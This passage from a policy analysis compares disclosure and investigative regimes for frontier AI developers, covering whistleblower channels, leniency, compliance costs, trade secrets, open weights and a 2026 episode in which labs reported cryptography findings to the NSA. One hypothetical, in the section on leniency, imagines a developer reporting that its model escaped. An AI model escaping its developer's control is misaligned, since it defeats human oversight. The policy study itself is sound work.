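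The European channel is wider. The AI Office opened it at the end of November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox while the whistleblower stays anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers, says the office can assess a concern even if the company has broken no law. This suits the engineer, who isn't accusing the managers of a crime.

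Protection from retaliation is less certain. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who reported breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. The EU's whistleblower rules have applied since then, but they may give little help to an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco. The office promises feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, but by then the developer could have released the model.

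The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) might fit the engineer best, because it covers a failure to respond to a serious danger as well as breaches of the law. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with three Democrats and two other Republicans. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office welcomed the support of 22 groups and argued that the nondisclosure agreements AI companies allegedly use discourage staff from coming forward. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. Like the four senators' disclosure bill, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends.

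All three laws reduce employers' control over their secrets. An employee who misunderstands a test could expose a valuable training method for no benefit, and the company could not punish an honest mistake. Protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company limits the damage, which is one reason none of the laws unconditionally protects employees who go to a newspaper.

Whistleblowers also make leniency work better. A company that knows its engineer may go to the government is in a similar position to a cartel member, because confessing earns much less leniency once officials have heard from someone else. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* advises companies that the Justice Department's refined rules on whistleblower timing make rapid internal investigations and early decisions more important. An AI law that offered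 leniency to companies and protection to whistleblowers could put the engineer's managers under similar pressure, provided that hiding the result was an offence.

### Do careless firms get away with it?

The obvious objection to leniency is that it rewards companies for admitting to things they should never have done, as Bosch's case shows. For four years, two of its German subsidiaries sold sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required American licences. Bosch's American export-control team had two people. Other companies warned Bosch several times that the rules might apply, and one mentioned a $300 million fine that the bureau had imposed on another firm for the same kind of violation. Bosch kept selling, and when it finally confessed, prosecutors dropped the case.

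Bosch still paid about $39.8 million, roughly three and a half times what it had earned. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* records that Bosch agreed to give up its $11.4 million profit, part of which counted towards the $36.2 million civil fine. It also added 66 people to its compliance staff. Prosecutors found no aggravating circumstances, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not wilful. A criminal conviction would have required proof that they were.

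The usual answer to the complaint is that a company should never suffer for reporting its own misconduct, but the authorities should still be free to punish the misconduct itself. The FAA comes close to this. It does not hold a pilot's report against the pilot, but it can still record the violation and punish deliberate ones. Bosch avoided prosecution but still had to pay for the illegal sales.

Investigators can use a report as a lead even when the law forbids using it as evidence. If a developer reports that its model escaped, for example, officials can demand the server logs the next day and prove the same facts. The developer's lawyers will foresee this and may advise silence. If the law also protects everything that officials find because of the report, a negligent developer could confess to all its failures at once and become almost impossible to punish. Legislators can choose a level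 of protection between these extremes, but any punishment they keep for the conduct gives firms a reason not to report it.

Granting immunity to developers that report is least difficult for hazardous capabilities, because discovering one is not wrongdoing and there is very little to excuse. It is more difficult for incidents, where the developer's own negligence may have caused the harm. Misuse falls in between, because a developer that reports a criminal customer has usually done nothing wrong unless it ignored earlier warnings about the account.

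Immunity could also depend on how quickly a developer reports, as it does for pilots. A developer that reported a danger within ten days of discovering it would receive full protection, and one that waited for months would lose it. The authority would then need to know when the company discovered the danger. The company's own account of the date would be unreliable, but the engineer who ran the test would remember it.

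## What each regime costs firms

Under a disclosure regime, even a developer with full immunity has to pay people to write its report, and it may also lose secrets or sales. Investigations can impose the same kinds of costs, but on fewer firms, and the costs are usually larger. Paperwork is probably the least important of these costs, though it is the easiest to estimate.

### The price of a report

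The Commerce Department estimated that the survey in its proposed reporting rule for large models would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the number of companies at between zero and 15. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, calculated that this came to 333 hours for each of 15 firms, or about eight weeks of one person's time. It said the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work but gave no estimate of its own. If the rule had covered only five firms, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

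At an assumed $200 an hour, the department's estimate comes to about $67,000 a year for each of 15 firms, or $670,000 if the estimate is ten times too low. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, quotes the bill author's office as saying that covered companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. Even the higher figure would be less than 1% of a $100 million training budget.

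CCIA's complaint about deadlines is stronger. Besides filing the quarterly reports, firms would have had to correct an incomplete answer within 14 days and answer requests for clarification within seven. To respond that quickly, a firm needs people on hand who know the answers, and an estimate of hours may not include the time they spend waiting. CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer the department's questions.

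For Europe, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. On a $500 million model, that would be $350,000 to $6.7 million. The estimate assumed models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the obligations the European Parliament wanted at the time, not the final ones. The Future Society called such costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules, so its estimate deserves the same caution as an industry group's complaint. But Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly meet the Code's most intensive requirements.

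The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated what an earlier version of California's bill would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The state's justice department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year, with eight staff. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of their agencies' costs. If ten developers split $2 million a year equally, each would pay $200,000, which could be more than it spent on writing the reports.

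None of these estimates covers the cost of being investigated. An assessment like METR's at Anthropic mostly takes up staff time, which a large company can spare without much trouble. A subpoena for every message about a model would cost far more, because the company's lawyers would have to read the messages before handing them over.

### Delay, lawsuits and secrets

The table compares the two regimes under six heads.

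| Cost | Disclosure regime | Investigative regime |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork | Regular work for every covered firm | Mostly record-keeping, until officials choose the firm |
| Delay to release | Usually short | Possibly weeks or months, if officials test the model or hold it back |
| Legal exposure | Fines for false or missing reports, and lawsuits that quote the reports | Internal messages and testimony, and any violations they reveal |
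| Loss of trade secrets | Summaries, which competitors can read if they are public | Code, weights and records, which few people see |
| Security risk | Sensitive reports from many firms in one place | Outsiders with access to the model |
| Uncertainty | What the firm has to report | Whether officials will investigate, and what they will do next |

Delay may be the largest cost. California requires a report at release, which need not delay the launch. Officials who can keep a model off the market can cost its developer much more. In June, for example, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. No one yet knows how long a European evaluation would take.

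A developer's legal exposure depends partly on what it reports. A victim's lawyers will want to read an incident report, even if it is short. A report on a hazardous capability is less likely to lead to a lawsuit and more likely to reveal a secret or prompt officials to restrict the model. Each report of misuse would take little work, but a developer with millions of customers might have to write many of them and would have to protect those customers' privacy.

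California considerably reduced developers' legal exposure under SB 53 before passing it. The version that the Assembly committee examined in August 2025 included fines of up to $10 million and mandatory annual audits from 2030. By September, lawmakers had cut the maximum fine to $1 million and removed the audits. These changes lowered developers' costs, but the smaller fine also weakened their incentive to disclose.

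Firms that report only to the government still have some reason to worry about their secrets. Guha and colleagues cite research on how companies have used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, as a legal form of corporate espionage. Financial analysts have used it to improve predictions of healthcare companies' share prices. The Commerce Department promised to treat AI reports as confidential, but CCIA wanted the rule to exempt them explicitly from such requests. The three state AI laws already include such an exemption for incident reports.

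CCIA also objected that the rule told firms to email their notifications. The notifications would have revealed which companies planned large training runs in the next six months. The more detailed answers that followed had to describe how each company protected its model weights, and the department would have prescribed how to submit them. A spy who obtained all the answers would have learned how every leading American developer protected its weights. An inspector who read the same documents at each company would not gather them in one place, though a careless or dishonest inspector could do a lot of damage at one company.

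### When each regime costs more in total

Disclosure spreads its costs over every covered firm, and investigation concentrates them on the firms that officials choose. Let N be the number of covered firms and c the yearly cost of reporting for each. Let k be the number of investigations in a year and I the cost of one to the firm concerned. Disclosure costs the industry more when

Nc > kI

As a hypothetical example, suppose reporting costs each firm $500,000 a year, while each investigation costs its target $5 million in staff time and legal fees, plus another $30 million if it delays a release.

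| Covered firms | Investigations a year | Total cost of disclosure | Total cost of investigation, no delays | Total cost of investigation, each with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | $7.5 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| 15 | 3 | $7.5 million | $15 million | $105 million |
| 150 | 3 | $75 million | $15 million | $105 million |
| 300 | 3 | $150 million | $15 million | $105 million |

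When disclosure covers only a few frontier developers, it costs firms less than investigation unless investigations are rare and quick. It costs more if a legislature lowers the threshold and brings in hundreds of firms that have little to report. The example slightly understates the cost of both regimes. It leaves out the records every firm must keep in case officials investigate, and the investigations a disclosure regime still needs so that firms report truthfully.

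Totals also don't show how the cost is divided among firms. With 15 firms and one investigation that delays a release, the average cost is about $2.3 million, but one firm pays $35 million and the other 14 pay nothing. Few people would object if that firm had hidden a danger, but if officials chose it at random and found nothing, it would have borne the whole cost of keeping the industry compliant. A government could refund part of the cost to firms that pass an inspection, though it would then have a financial reason to find something wrong.

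### Small developers and published weights

A report takes about as long to write at a small firm as at a large one. If reporting cost $500,000 a year, it would take 1.25% of the revenue of a developer that earns $40 million, and 0.0025% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. Guha and colleagues warn that disclosure rules can favour established companies for this reason, and that very expensive rules work much like a licensing requirement. They see the same problem with extensive audits, which also burden companies that update their products continuously.

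The trade group Chamber of Progress made a similar argument against SB 53, saying that the bill's safety protocols would divert start-ups from innovation. But the group was objecting to a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs, which the final bill did not use. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, smaller frontier developers do not have to produce safety frameworks or quarterly summaries, and can publish a shorter report. The law does not apply to most start-ups, because they never train a large enough model. The Commerce Department likewise expected its rule to affect only "well-resourced technology companies".

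Exempting firms below a threshold saves small firms money, but some dangerous models may go unreported. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk because a capable model may need less of it. A revenue threshold has a similar weakness, since a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. American securities law offers a compromise by letting smaller companies report less instead of exempting them entirely. A similar rule for AI might require a small developer to file a one-page report with the government only when a test finds something alarming.

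Developers that publish their model weights have a different complaint. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) criticised a draft government guide to misuse that recommended preventing theft of the weights and limiting access. Such advice assumes that one company keeps the weights in one place, whereas open projects depend on giving them away. ICLE fears that the advice would push AI towards a few large companies with closed models, though it supports this with reasoning and has no measurements.

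The objection is stronger against a duty to protect weights than against a duty to report on them. If the Commerce Department asks an open developer how it protects its weights, the developer can truthfully answer that it doesn't, because anyone can download them. It may not be able to answer the department's other question, about who possesses them. A duty to report misuse would cost the developer little, but the state would also learn little, because the developer can't see what most users do.

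An official test would expose fewer of an open developer's secrets than a closed developer's, since the examiner could download the model like anyone else. Delaying the test could be riskier with an open model, though, because nobody can recall the copies if officials find a danger after release. A test meant to prevent harm from an open model therefore has to come before release, when it is most expensive for the developer.

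### A report that spreads the danger

A developer that reports a hazardous capability may have to describe how to produce a virus or break into a bank, whereas a factory can report a chemical leak without teaching anyone to make the chemical. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53's public reports could show malicious actors where a model's safeguards are weak, and that even the required explanation of what a company had removed from a report, and why, might reveal sensitive information.

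A report that leaves out the method still reveals that the method exists. A mathematician who hears that somebody has found a weakness in a particular cipher knows that it is worth searching for, which may be the most useful hint. The developer therefore has to decide which facts to write down, prepare different versions for different readers, and protect the full one. This work takes up the time of the few experts who found the danger.

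Investigation has a security advantage over disclosure because an official can read the dangerous details on the developer's own computers, so no copy has to leave the building. But somebody has to tell the official that those details exist. A developer could send a short, vague notice and show the official the details during a visit, which would combine the two regimes at modest cost.

Anthropic has handled this problem in two ways. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so explaining them did little harm. Later that year, the company had findings about cryptography that is in use, and it published almost nothing about how it had made them.

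### After the laboratories told the government

Those later findings show how else reporting can burden a firm. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

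The Trump administration asked the firms to pause their cryptography research, VandeHei reports, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times' account, in which the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

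On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The week's conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

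The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing accounts that it had asked for a pause.

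The request itself is disputed. If the newspaper reports are right, the companies told the government about a danger and the government responded by asking them to stop a line of research. The request may well have been sensible. Billions of people rely on encryption, and having more time to replace it could justify delaying one branch of mathematics by a few months. But the companies that reported the danger would have lost those months of research, while a laboratory that had done the same work and said nothing could have continued.

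A government can reduce this penalty for honest reporting by applying the restriction to everyone who does the research, whoever reported it, but it would have to investigate to find out who else is doing it. It could also promise in advance how long a pause will last and who can lift it. VandeHei describes almost the opposite arrangement, in which the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of the government's handling of the episode, but the secrecy means developers can't predict the consequences of their next report.

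At least two companies reported anyway. They had their own reasons to, because they use the same encryption as everyone else and need other organisations to replace it too. Both are now hurrying to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. A developer would have less reason to accept a possible restriction if the danger threatened only others.

### Do investigations slow innovation?

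ICLE and Chamber of Progress both argue that broad rules about hypothetical dangers discourage useful work. Chamber of Progress adds that companies might face investigation over what a model could enable rather than what it has done, and might move their research out of California or abroad. The discouraging effect is plausible, since a developer that expects trouble for any work on a subject may stop studying it. Neither group gives evidence of how much research has stopped or moved.

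The best measurements of how inspections affect firms come from outside the AI industry. California's random workplace safety inspections did no detectable harm to the firms' business. This suggests that the ordinary burden of an inspection is small, but a warehouse safety inspection doesn't threaten the firm's next product. An AI developer faces more risk, because officials may learn its plans or delay a model that rivals are trying to match.

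If the pause in the encryption episode happened, the government directly slowed AI research after a voluntary disclosure, without a subpoena or surprise inspection. The power to restrict a model or a line of research probably discourages innovation much more than the power to ask questions about it. Firms therefore have reason to fear restrictions under either regime, and those worried about legal fees have more reason to dislike investigation.

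Oversight can also benefit the firms that pay for it. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI had said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first. Investors and governments have to take much of this on trust, and an examination by someone the company didn't choose would make it easier to believe.

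There is some evidence from accounting that inspections can benefit honest companies. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Guha and colleagues cite research which found that its inspections improved audits and made companies' financial reports more credible. Auditors had to spend time and money on the inspections, and critics call the board wasteful, but honest companies benefited from the added credibility. Even so, the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

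Companies can also seek the credibility of an audit while avoiding close scrutiny. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, publicised a civil rights audit of its product. According to Guha and colleagues, the company appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the result. If customers can't tell such an audit from a demanding one, a developer that chooses the demanding audit pays more without gaining more trust.

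Disclosure rules may also make competition between developers fairer. SB 53's supporters said its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily, and Tech Policy Press' *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready* makes a similar point about Europe's strictest rules, which apply to only a handful of companies. If that is right, such rules add little cost for a careful developer but make a careless rival pay for tests it had skipped. This benefit disappears if the rival can copy the careful firm's paperwork without doing the tests, which is hard to prevent unless somebody checks.

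Making firms more alike does not always help their customers, however. Guha and colleagues mention a study which found that compulsory price disclosure softened competition between petrol stations, especially in poorer areas, because operators could coordinate more easily. AI developers that can read each other's safety frameworks might similarly settle on the least demanding one that regulators accept.
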